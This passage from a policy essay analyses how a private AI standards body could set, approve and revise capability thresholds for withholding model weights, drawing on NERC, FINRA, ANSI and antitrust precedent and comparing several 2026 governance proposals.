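In the cyberattack example, the formula could set the cut-off five percentage points below the share of networks that professional testers take over. If professionals take over 50 percent, the cut-off is 45 percent. If the committee introduces harder networks and professionals take over only 42 percent, the cut-off falls to 37 percent without a new filing. The committee would still choose the networks and the testers. An opponent could argue that those choices are policy, but the argument becomes weaker as the approved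 method specifies them more closely.

The supervisor probably could not approve the annex "as amended from time to time", because the committee could then write binding law that no official had seen. When federal agencies cite a private standard in their regulations, they must name a particular edition, and the regulation does not cover later ones.

Approving a formula doesn't end disputes about it either. The horseracing law requires the Authority to submit its fee formula to the FTC. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky found one such formula, based on prize money, "arbitrary and capricious". None of the horseracing or FINRA cases above concerned a safety limit that changed by formula, so this route is untested for capability thresholds.

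A second route is to let a change take effect when the body files it. Securities law allows this for an SRO's fees, internal administration and interpretations of existing rules. The SEC has added other categories in the Code of Federal Regulations, including changes that don't significantly affect investors or the public interest and don't significantly burden competition. For these changes, the SRO must give the SEC five business days' notice before filing and must normally wait 30 days after filing before it applies the change. A cut-off that stops a rival's release would hardly fit this category. The body could more plausibly call it an interpretation of the main rule, but a new number that changes who can publish looks much more like a new rule.

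The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days of filing, and must then open proceedings to approve or disapprove it. It did both in 2021 for data fees at two exchanges (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC and MIAX Emerald, LLC*, 2021). Before 2010 the SEC could cancel a change, but the Dodd-Frank Act removed that power, according to a 2011 SEC release. A suspension doesn't invalidate the rule for the time it was in force.

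An AI law could let the body tighten a cut-off in this way. Members would then have to withhold weights during the 60 days, when they could otherwise still publish. Thomas thinks the nondelegation doctrine rules this out, because SRO rules can't take effect without government approval. That seems too strong in general, since Congress has long let some SRO filings take effect at once, but he may well be right about a rule that blocks a product.

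The horseracing plaintiffs also argued that people might have to obey the Authority's rules before the FTC could change them. The Fifth Circuit called this hypothetical and left it for a case in which it had happened. The FTC still had to approve each of the Authority's rules before it took effect, so the decision gives little support to a binding cut-off with no prior approval.

Emergency approval by the supervisor would be safer in court, because a government agency would make the decision and the nondelegation objection would mostly disappear. The SEC can put a rule change into effect immediately if this appears necessary to protect investors or keep markets orderly, and the SRO then files it in the ordinary way. The horseracing law once let the FTC adopt an immediate interim rule to protect horses or the integrity of races. In 2022 Congress replaced that clause with a general power for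 the FTC to change the Authority's rules, although ordinary administrative law still lets agencies skip advance notice for good cause. For AI, the practical difficulty would be that the supervisor would need someone who could read a test report and make a defensible decision within days.

The body could also issue guidance. Under the horseracing law, the Authority can issue guidance that interprets an existing rule or explains how it will enforce one, and the guidance takes effect on the day the Authority submits it to the FTC. The law limits such guidance to the Authority's own administration and any other matters the FTC specifies. The Authority conceded in the Fifth Circuit that its guidance does not have the force of law.

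An AI body could announce that it would investigate any release with an upper bound above 35 percent. A cautious member would probably withhold its weights. A member that published anyway would have broken the rule only if the body could show that the weights enabled unskilled attackers. By then, people would have copied them. Such guidance is legally easy to issue but does little to stop the members most likely to publish. It would be more useful for changing how testers elicit capabilities, if the approved rule already requires them to use the best available methods.

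### Does approval prevent capture?

The argument for requiring approval is that companies shouldn't have the final say on a rule that affects their rivals. Under Section 215, FERC must not defer to NERC on competition. The same clause in an AI law would let the regulator rely on the body's engineers for how to run a test while judging for itself whether the threshold favored developers that keep their weights closed.

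There is some evidence that supervisors find real faults in the standards they review. In 2006, NERC asked FERC to approve 107 standards. FERC approved 83 of them the following year and told NERC to improve 56 of those. This batch was unusual, though, because the industry had written many of the standards as voluntary guidelines.

Securities law also moved toward closer supervision over time. The Cato Institute recounts that the 1934 Act left exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's powers over the exchanges' rules in 1975 because of gaps in the exchanges' performance.

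Even so, SEC approval of rules did not prevent capture by large dealers. The SEC had been reviewing the rules of the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for two decades when it found in 1996 that large dealers had gained undue influence over the association. The association had failed to act against quoting practices that raised investors' costs. Two academics, not the SEC, had first drawn attention to the pattern in the dealers' prices.

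An agency that only approves filings can't correct a rule unless someone files a change. If closed developers preferred a threshold that had become too strict, they could keep it by never proposing to loosen it. Open developers would be better protected if the agency could also order a change or write one itself. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate.

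The Cato Institute argues that the closer supervision needed to make an SRO constitutional undermines the reason for having one, because it brings back the approvals, appeals and waiting that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The timings above partly support this. FERC's review can take as long as a fast drafting project at NERC, although Congress can limit approval to two months, as it did for the FTC. The institute itself suggests fixed deadlines for agency review.

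One way to enforce a deadline is deemed approval, used at the SEC, in which a proposal counts as approved if the regulator doesn't act in time. For model weights, this should apply only to proposals that tighten a threshold. If an overworked agency missed the deadline on a proposal to loosen one, members could publish models that no official had considered.

Thomas says that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be subject to political control. He worries that a politicized supervisor could take over the drafting by editing the SRO's rules. He would limit edits to the SRO's listed subjects, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts review disputes. He notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit rules, which suggests that in finance the danger has so far been more potential than actual.

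Companies can also put pressure on an industry body through its supervisor. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the owner of the Kentucky Derby asked the FTC in September 2026 to review the horseracing Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. The company had won the case about the fee formula in April, so its complaints were not necessarily frivolous. A large AI developer could make the same kind of request whenever a threshold threatened one of its releases.

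AI companies would still face political pressure without a supervisor. Thomas recounts that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A supervisor that had to meet deadlines and publish its reasons might be easier to hold to account than officials negotiating in private.

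### If the body has no supervisor

A purely voluntary body needs nobody's approval. Its members could agree by contract to follow the annex, and a new cut-off could bind them after 14 days. The Cato Institute says that voluntary protocols and nonbinding evaluations differ constitutionally from a body that can fine companies or block deployment.

Without a regulator's supervision, the members would lose the legal protection it can bring. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, a state agency controlled by practicing dentists, was not immune from antitrust law when it told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because the state had not actively supervised it. Closed AI developers who agreed to keep an open rival's product off the market would be in a similar position, with even less claim to immunity because they are not a state agency. Safety would be a better reason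 than protecting dentists' income, but a court might still not accept it.

A body with a supervisor could still use contracts to save time. Members could agree to follow a tighter cut-off at once, and the supervisor's approval would later extend it to every developer the law covers. In the April example, members that agreed would have applied the 35 percent cut-off from May 4, even if approval had taken until December.

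This would work only if their consent was real. Horsemen have to accept the Authority's rules to race, and FBT Gibbons calls it a central open question whether they thereby waive their rights knowingly and voluntarily. If a developer had to join the AI body to sell its models, it could similarly argue that it had not voluntarily agreed to a cut-off that the supervisor had not yet approved.

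## Who gets a vote

If a rule forces companies to withhold model weights, they will want to know who voted for it. NERC, ANSI and FINRA all try to stop companies with a stake in a decision from controlling it. NERC does this through how it counts votes, ANSI through how it selects voters, and FINRA by not having its members vote on ordinary rules.

### Three ways to allocate votes

NERC counts votes by segment, a class of voters with a shared interest. It has ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and governments. A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight of 1, so 70 generators can't outvote 12 power traders by numbers alone. In a smaller segment, each vote adds 0.1, so a segment with three votes has a weight of 0.3.

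NERC requires a 75 percent response and two-thirds approval. It counts abstentions toward the response but not in the approval calculation, and it treats "no" votes the same way unless the voter gives a reason.

ANSI limits how much of the consensus body, the group that votes on a standard, can come from one interest category, such as producers or users. Under its traditional criteria, no category should make up more than a third of the group for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. If the group lacks balance, the organization developing the standard has to look for members from the missing categories. ANSI can also approve a different formula for balance. Members' votes usually count equally.

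FINRA's board decides which rules to send to the SEC. The by-laws require more public governors than industry governors, and public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Small firms elect three, midsize firms one and large firms three, and the board fills the other three industry seats. On a board with eleven public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, the industry governors would need two more votes for a majority.

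This arrangement partly goes back to the SEC's 1996 finding that large dealers had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor. To settle the case, the predecessor agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

### A worked ballot

Suppose an AI body asks its voters to approve the trigger from the earlier cyberattack example, under which members must withhold a model's weights if the upper bound of its score reaches 45 percent. The body has five segments and uses NERC's formula. (The votes are invented, and everyone in the pool votes.)

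| Segment | Yes votes | Share in favor | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Open-weight developers | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Deployers (companies that use the models) | 12 of 20 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Evaluators and academics | 11 of 12 | 92% | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Public-interest groups | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Total | 30 of 45 | | 3.3 | 2.22 |

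For a segment with *n* counted votes, *y* of them in favor, the weight *w* is *n*/10 or 1, whichever is smaller. The approval rate adds up the segments' weighted yes votes and divides by the sum of their weights:

Σ(*w* × *y*/*n*) / Σ*w* = 2.22 / 3.3 = 67.2 percent

The trigger passes, since it needs 66.7 percent.

NERC's written rule gives a different answer if read literally. The last step divides the weighted yes votes by the number of segments voting, and NERC (2008) describes it in much the same words. Dividing 2.22 by five gives 44 percent, so the trigger fails. On that reading the trigger could never pass, because even if all 45 voters said yes, the result would be 3.3 divided by five, or 66 percent.

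In practice NERC divides by the summed weights, as its *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* shows for two standards. A revision of the physical security standard received 3.888 weighted yes votes from segments with a total weight of 6.4, and NERC reported 60.75 percent, which is 3.888 divided by 6.4. FAC-003-5 received 5.725 out of 6.3, or 90.87 percent. Nine segments voted on FAC-003-5, so dividing by the number of segments, as the rule literally says, would have produced 63.6 percent and defeated a standard that 227 of the 257 counted voters supported.

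NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) also uses the summed weights, in an example where five small segments reduce the divisor from 10 to 8.2. An AI body should write out the formula in its rules, because otherwise a company that lost a close ballot would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

### Why frontier developers would carry little weight

The nine developers in the worked ballot have 0.9 of the total weight of 3.3, or 27 percent. Opponents need more than a third to block a proposal, so the developers together could not stop a threshold that everyone else supported. Each developer's vote counts for 0.1, twice as much as a deployer's, but there are few developers, and their number is unlikely to change much because few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

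NERC has the same problem with the operators of regional grids. Only eight of them were in the ballot pool for the physical security standard, so their segment could not have reached full weight even if all eight had voted. A review group recommended that NERC give full weight to that segment and to the one for regional reliability organizations, which is also small.

An AI body could do the same for developers, but small changes of this kind can decide a close ballot:

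| Change to the worked ballot | Weighted yes / total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 / 3.3 | 67.2%, passes |
| Both developer segments get full weight | 2.92 / 4.4 | 66.3%, fails |
| Every segment gets full weight | 3.52 / 5.0 | 70.3%, passes |
| A seventh open-weight developer joins and votes no | 2.22 / 3.4 | 65.2%, fails |
| All nine developers also vote as deployers | 2.13 / 3.3 | 64.7%, fails |
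| Closed developers don't vote | 1.92 / 3.0 | 63.9%, fails |
| No developer votes | 1.92 / 2.4 | 79.9%, passes |

If both developer segments had full weight, developers would hold 45 percent of the vote and could block any threshold by voting together. That might be acceptable in a voluntary body, which can't do much without its developers, but in a body whose rules bind everyone, it would give the regulated companies a veto.

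Deployers make up 20 of the 45 voters, or 44 percent, well above the third that ANSI's criteria allow for a safety standard. To meet that limit, the body would have to recruit more voters from other categories or reduce the deployers to 12. If seven of those 12 voted yes, the trigger would pass with 25 of 37 votes, or 67.6 percent. The three closed developers would still have only three votes.

All these results also depend on who defines the segments. The body could put open and closed developers in one segment, or split the deployers into hospitals, banks and software companies, each with its own weight. It would be sensible to settle the segments before anyone drafts the first threshold, when members can't yet calculate which division would help them.

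### Who votes at NERC

NERC's weights are only fair if people from every segment take part, and many don't. The group eligible to join ballot pools shrank by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, according to NERC. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short of members. Only a relatively small share of the organizations that could join this group have done so, and many that have to follow the standards haven't joined.

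In the ballot on the physical security standard, five segments, made up mostly of utilities, generators and power traders, had 5.0 of the total weight of 6.4. Large and small electricity users together had 0.1, from a single vote. The large-user segment's only member, Luminant Mining Company, did not vote. Luminant Energy, a company in the same corporate group, belonged to the traders' segment. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities was the only government body that voted.

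Large companies can also vote several times. A company and its affiliates share one voting membership per segment, according to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026), but they can join every segment for which they qualify. On the physical security standard, Duke Energy voted no in four segments, and FirstEnergy voted no in four and yes in a fifth.

Some respondents told the task force redesigning NERC's process that large utilities with many lines of business can dominate ballots. Others valued being able to vote in each of their roles. The task force considered making each corporate group choose one sector and requiring sector representatives to publish their reasons for each vote. It also found that a company's votes may not match its management's positions, and that some people vote no because they haven't read the draft.

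Multiple votes would be a bigger problem for an AI body. Google trains closed models, publishes the weights of smaller ones, rents computing power to other developers, and uses AI throughout its own business. It might qualify as a closed developer, an open-weight developer and a deployer. Google also has a representative on NERC's technical committee, in a seat for large electricity customers, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). An AI body should probably allow one vote per corporate group and let each group choose its segment once a year, well before any ballot.

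### The vote against plastic conduit

Competitors have used a safety vote to keep a product off the market. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code did not approve plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires in a building. Indian Head, which made such conduit from polyvinyl chloride (PVC), proposed that the next edition approve it, and one of the association's expert panels agreed.

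The association's members could still reject the proposal by a simple majority at their annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, worked with other steel companies to recruit about 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including employees and sales agents. The steel companies spent more than $100,000, seated the recruits together and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition, and few had the documents needed to follow the debate.

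The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which upheld the result because nobody had broken the rules. Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that Allied Tube did not have antitrust immunity. The company had argued that it did because companies have a right to lobby governments, and governments would go on to adopt the code. The Court held that a company is not immune for harm a standard does directly in the market if it has an economic interest in the standard and decision-making power in the private association of market participants that sets it. Here, the harm came from builders and inspectors following the code before any government had acted.

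Burning PVC gives off toxic fumes, so the safety concern was real. Open weights also pose a real danger, so a biased vote against publishing them could look respectable. The expert panel had approved the conduit, but an open meeting overturned its decision. An AI body with a carefully balanced committee could likewise lose control of the outcome if a larger, less balanced group had the final vote.

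NERC's segments would have made the steel companies' plan less effective, because hundreds of new voters in the producers' segment could not raise its weight above 1. But the companies could have placed a few recruits in several small segments, and ten new voters would be enough to give an empty segment full weight. NERC's affiliate rule would apply to employees who registered on behalf of the same company, but not to an academic or nonprofit that depended on undisclosed funding from that company.

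### What antitrust law asks of a standards vote

After *Allied Tube*, a court will generally judge a safety standard under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. The Supreme Court tied that treatment to standards based on objective expert judgment and set through procedures that keep members with a stake in stifling competition from biasing the result. It did not prescribe a voting formula, so a balanced vote is useful evidence for the body but doesn't guarantee that it would win.

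A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do in its name. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers after volunteers on its boiler committee, including an executive of a dominant manufacturer, used the society's authority to suggest that a competitor's safety device violated the society's code. An AI body would face the same risk if an engineer from a closed developer used the body's letterhead to tell customers that a rival's model probably exceeded the threshold.

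The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust suits. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's standards work, and a body that notifies the government in time pays actual damages instead of triple. To qualify, a body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so a developer that packed a vote could still have to pay triple damages. The act covers voluntary standards, so it suits an ANSI-style body better than one whose members must follow its standards.

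Safety alone is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An AI body would have a stronger defense if it could show that its test identifies dangerous models, whoever makes them, than if it argued that competition in AI is itself dangerous.

The article *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes antitrust as the central legal limit on private AI governance. It recommends transparent procedures, due process and carefully limited information sharing. These measures would make a lawsuit harder to win, but they wouldn't remove the underlying problem that some voters sell products that compete with the ones they might ban.

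### Closed developers voting on open weights

In the worked ballot, the three closed developers determine the result. The trigger passes at 67.2 percent with their votes and fails at 63.9 percent without them. Of all the voters, they also have the most to gain from a strict threshold.

There are still good arguments for letting closed developers vote. They usually reach a dangerous capability first, so they may know the most about what it looks like and how far a test underestimates it. Some of them also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the rule would apply to those releases too. A rule can also be right even if it benefits the people who vote for it. If a model would let unskilled criminals take over company networks, the profit closed developers would make from withholding its weights is a poor reason to publish them.

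The body needs developers' knowledge more than their votes. Developers could give evidence, share test results and comment on drafts without voting on the threshold. The body could also publish every vote alongside the developer's share of revenue from closed models. This would help a supervisor or a court notice when votes followed commercial interests too closely, though it would not change the incentives.

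Excluding only the closed developers would be unfair in the other direction, because the six open-weight developers have at least as strong a financial interest. Excluding both kinds seems more defensible. The trigger would then pass with 79.9 percent, and those who use the models, test them or bear the risk would decide. But a voluntary body can't easily keep members who have no say over its most important rule.

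The body could let developers vote on the test but not on the cut-off. This would use their expertise where it matters most, but it wouldn't eliminate the conflict of interest. A closed developer could support a test on which open models score badly, and an open developer could support one too hard for any current model.

### Open-weight developers and start-ups

Open-weight developers would bear most of the burden of a threshold, which is the best argument for giving them votes. They also know how people modify models after release, so they could point out where a fine-tuning test was unrealistic. If developers can leave the body, a rule passed over the objections of all six, as in the worked ballot, may end up binding only the companies that never intended to publish their weights, even though the rule may be correct.

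The objection to giving open developers a vote is that they would be voting on their own releases and would naturally prefer a high threshold. A reasonable compromise might give them enough votes to force another round of comment but not enough to block a threshold permanently. NERC's formula doesn't quite do this, because the six open developers, who have 18 percent of the weight, can block a proposal every time it comes up if they get enough deployers or others to join them.

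Rules that leave open models out can also hurt their developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites sources who describe an unpublished White House framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which seems to cover only closed ones. Some in the industry thought leaving open models out would help companies trying to catch up, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". One source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. A developer of open models without a vote or a seat might not find out which definition had excluded it.

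Start-ups have a similar case, since a threshold could keep them out of a market before they entered it. FINRA recognizes this by reserving three seats for small firms. But start-ups are cheap to create, so a large company could fund several and gain votes in a segment meant for its challengers. A body could check ownership, but it would also have to decide how much dependence on a larger company is too much. Nolan reports that four senior Google researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, and that its investors include Google's parent, Alphabet, which is also providing computing power for at least the first year. It isn't obvious whether such a company should count as independent of Google in a ballot.

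Small companies may also lack the staff to use their votes. Some electricity companies have told NERC that they can't keep up with its comment periods and ballots, even though they must follow the standards. A start-up with 30 engineers would find it even harder to evaluate a 200-network cyber test in 45 days. A fund for independent technical advice might help it more than a vote would.

### Foreign companies and governments

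The case for foreign voters is strongest for Chinese developers, which make most of the leading open models. A threshold they helped write would be more useful than one they ignored. Yet if they weren't bound by the result, they might vote to loosen a rule for their US competitors or to tighten it to keep those competitors from publishing. US officials would also worry about sharing confidential tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons with companies under pressure from Beijing.

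NERC lets Canadian companies vote, and BC Hydro and Manitoba Hydro took part in its ballot on physical security. Canadian authorities have their own procedures for making the standards binding. Nova Scotia Power, for example, follows NERC standards that the province's regulator has approved, under an agreement that NERC's board voted to update in April 2026. An AI body could likewise give a foreign developer a vote once the developer had accepted the rule, by contract or under its own country's law.

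A supervisor that voted on a threshold and then reviewed it would be approving its own decision. This is an argument against giving supervisors a vote, even if an accountable government should decide how much risk is acceptable, as the UK parliamentary committee concluded. The proposal for a smaller ballot body at NERC would have let state and provincial agencies vote but excluded regulators that oversee NERC.

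An advisory role is another option. WIRAB exists because western governors petitioned for it under the Federal Power Act, which entitles it to advise NERC and FERC. Its members are mostly utility commissioners and directors of state energy offices. An AI body could give state governments or allied countries a similar right to publish advice on a draft threshold, and could be required to answer that advice in writing before the vote. This would be slower than a simple ballot, though probably faster than giving every government a vote and negotiating for each one.

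### The public

Members of the public would be the main victims of an attack that used a published model, and they would also lose the benefits if the body banned a safe one. Both interests are hard to represent. Some of the hospitals that might suffer a cyberattack would also like to run an open model on their own machines, and a public-interest group that focuses on catastrophic risks may not speak for them.

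NERC's experience suggests that inviting public-interest groups to vote doesn't ensure that they will have much weight. Electricity users have two segments of their own but supplied less than 2 percent of the weight in the ballot on physical security. A body could guarantee public-interest groups full weight, however few took part. In the worked ballot, each of the four groups would then count for 0.25, five times as much as a deployer. That would also make each group more attractive to anyone who wanted to buy influence, so the body would need strict rules on who funds them.

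FINRA's public governors avoid some of these difficulties. The board can pay them, give them staff and expect them to read the papers, which volunteers often don't have time to do. But they answer to the board that selects them rather than to any public constituency. An AI body would also struggle to find people who understand frontier AI and have no material tie to a developer. A professor whose laboratory depends on free computing power from a developer would meet a narrow definition of independence but would still have a material tie to that company.

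### Deciding without a ballot

An AI body could avoid most of these questions by letting expert staff decide after public comment. The NERC task force considered such a process, modeled on FERC's rulemaking. NERC would publish a draft with an explanation of each requirement, revise it in response to comments, repeat this once if necessary, and send the result to its board. Everyone would have the same opportunity to comment, no company could vote several times, and the timetable would be more predictable.

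The main advantage for a weights threshold would be that no company voted on the release of a competitor's product. This would also weaken an antitrust claim based on *Allied Tube*, because the companies would no longer have the decision-making power that the Supreme Court found decisive. They could still face a claim if they had agreed among themselves to fund a body they expected to ban open models, or if they appointed its staff.

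NERC's task force saw two problems with not holding a ballot. Nobody would know how much support a standard had, so companies might challenge it when it came up for approval. Staff would also have to decide how much each comment should count. An AI body would find that especially hard if one developer submitted a detailed objection based on confidential tests and 5,000 people sent a short letter supporting the threshold. A ballot at least counts opinions by a fixed rule, even if the rule is arbitrary.

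Who influences the staff also matters. Shockley, in *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*, worries that whoever configures NERC's planned AI drafting tool and chooses its reference material will build a point of view into every standard. Reviewers tend to react to the text they are given and may not notice what is missing. The concern would be greater for an AI body, because its staff might well draft a threshold using a model made by one of the companies the threshold would bind.

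NERC itself plans to keep a ballot. As Shockley describes the plan, anyone in the ballot body who had taken part in at least one comment period could vote in a single 30-day ballot, which would still need a two-thirds weighted majority to pass. If it failed, there would be at most one more ballot. Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, listed the vote on these changes for October 16 to 26, 2026.

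Requiring voters to comment first would have been awkward for the steel companies' recruits, who had nothing to say about plastic conduit. The requirement would be a much weaker barrier today because AI could easily write a different comment for each of 230 recruits. An AI industry body could make comments harder to fake by asking commenters about their own tests or experience and checking a sample of the answers before opening the ballot.

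## What the AI bodies proposed in 2026 say about procedure

Between June and September 2026, AI companies, officials, members of Congress and one independent author proposed at least eight plans for governing the most capable models. The plans usually specify which developers would have to take part and which agency would oversee them. Most don't cover how members would vote, which NERC has spent more than two years deciding for its own members. They also rarely specify how anyone would choose the level of danger at which a developer must withhold weights.

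### Eight plans side by side

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that industry would fund and a federal agency could veto. In July, Hassabis called for a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would start with voluntary reviews and could later make them compulsory. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own plan. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop that plan, and that the SEC would oversee the body.

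On July 30 Thomas published a much more detailed design, because he thought the earlier proposals had said too little about how such a body would work. The companies were meanwhile working on a standards body of their own, which OpenAI confirmed on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks started before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on September 12. Stan reports that the companies turned to a Standards Authority without federal oversight after the White House's draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

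Other plans would put a government agency in charge. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) leaves the choice of agency open. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with rulemaking power, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

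| Plan | Who drafts thresholds | Who votes | Who approves | Revision | Open weights | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | NIST or the body | Not stated; the board mixes industry and independent directors | A federal agency has a veto | No timetable | Not mentioned | Pass marks, voting rules, deadlines |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first consulting developers | Not stated; the board includes open-source representatives | Federal oversight of some kind | Tests updated perhaps quarterly | Could cover open and closed models | What counts as passing |
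| Treasury-backed plan | Not public | Not public | SEC, reportedly | Not public | Not public | Nearly everything |
| Thomas's design | The body's technical staff | A board with an independent majority | The supervisor, which can also edit | The supervisor can demand a rule by a deadline | The supervisor keeps a registry of cleared models | Deadline for the supervisor's own approval |
| Standards Authority | Not announced | Not announced | No government agency | Not announced | Not announced | Enforcement, among other things |
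| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI develops standards | No industry vote | Nobody approves or blocks a release | Standards updated over time | No separate rule | Cut-offs |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers, in their own safety frameworks | No industry vote | An agency, with several options for its powers | Agency reviews coverage at least yearly | No separate rule | How much risk is "significant" |
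| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers, within minimum requirements | No industry vote | Under Secretary | Coverage threshold can rise but not fall | Covered by training compute | Minimum requirements, left to later rules |

### Who has to take part, and what is too dangerous

Most of the numbers in these plans determine which companies a rule covers, not which models are too dangerous to publish. Google, Thomas and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all start from a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Google considers compute alone insufficient and wants NIST or the new body to replace the compute threshold promptly with a capability test. That test would cover models that could "meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks" or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. Drafters would still have to decide what "meaningfully" means, as they would with OpenAI's own biology threshold.

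Thomas would let the supervisor, not the industry body, revise the compute threshold and eventually replace it. Membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate a developer that had obviously arranged its business to avoid membership.

A fixed figure of 10^26 already looks too high, because Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more compute than that to train. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Under Secretary could raise the coverage threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary is more likely to want to lower it, because better training methods will keep reducing the compute that a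 dangerous model needs.

Anthropic's figure is ten times lower, at 10^25, but it adds a financial test. A developer is covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it could also exempt a start-up that trained a dangerous model for $100 million and released the weights. The FRONTIER Act also uses financial tiers, but it would require transparency and incident reports from any developer above 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another online commentary. Only richer developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit.

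Hassabis defines a "Frontier-class" model by its benchmark scores rather than by compute, and the body would regularly update the benchmarks "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". Models below the frontier would be exempt. A moving threshold may be sensible for deciding which models to test first, but it could fail badly for open weights. If the body raised the required scores every quarter to match the best closed models, an open model six months behind would fall short each time, even when it could do everything the best closed model had done half a year earlier. Its developer could then publish it without review.

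Hassabis may have meant only that the tests should get harder, not that the level of danger should rise with them. The body could prevent this problem by keeping a model in the frontier class once it passes a fixed danger level, however far the leading models have advanced. The voluntary White House testing framework seems to have a similar weakness. It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a person familiar with a briefing as saying that officials had not clearly defined either term.

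The plans also cover different dangers. Google focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. A body that adopted Google's list would have no reason to write a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic says it has already met. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body would choose which dangers to cover before it votes on any threshold, and that choice can matter more than the vote.

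### Who drafts, and who votes

Only Thomas's proposal describes a voting system. Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from employees on loan from member companies, and a board would approve them. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. The member developers would elect the industry governors, because a seat for every company would make the board too large and let individual firms push rules that favored them.

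Thomas's plan comes close to deciding without a ballot, since developers would vote for governors and not for thresholds. But how the governors are elected would matter a great deal, and Thomas doesn't specify a method. If a simple majority of members filled each industry seat, the six open-weight developers in the earlier worked ballot could take every seat, leaving the three closed developers with none. Proportional voting would give the closed developers a share.

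He also wants each new governor to have majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should produce governors whom companies respect, and it prevents either side from packing the board, but it also gives the industry governors a veto over every independent candidate. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block all replacements, and after three independent governors had left, industry would have a five-to-four majority. A law based on this design should let governors stay until they are replaced, or have the supervisor fill seats that remain empty too long.

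Google says only that the board would combine independent directors and industry representatives, not which group would have a majority. Hassabis would include open-source representatives, who would represent the companies that a weights rule would restrict most. One or two seats on a board of twelve wouldn't be enough to block a decision, and he doesn't say who would choose these representatives.

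Hassabis gives more detail about the tests. The body would first develop them with the leading developers, then build the expertise to write its own, which it would keep secret. Secrecy would stop developers from training on the test tasks, and writing its own tests would gradually make the body less dependent on people whose employers want a particular result. Until then, the companies under review would help write the tests for their own models.

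A slower and more open process has begun separately at INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join. Google wants its FARO to draw on ANSI standards, so INCITS could settle terms and methods by consensus while the industry body chooses the cut-offs.

### Approval, and what happens when it is late

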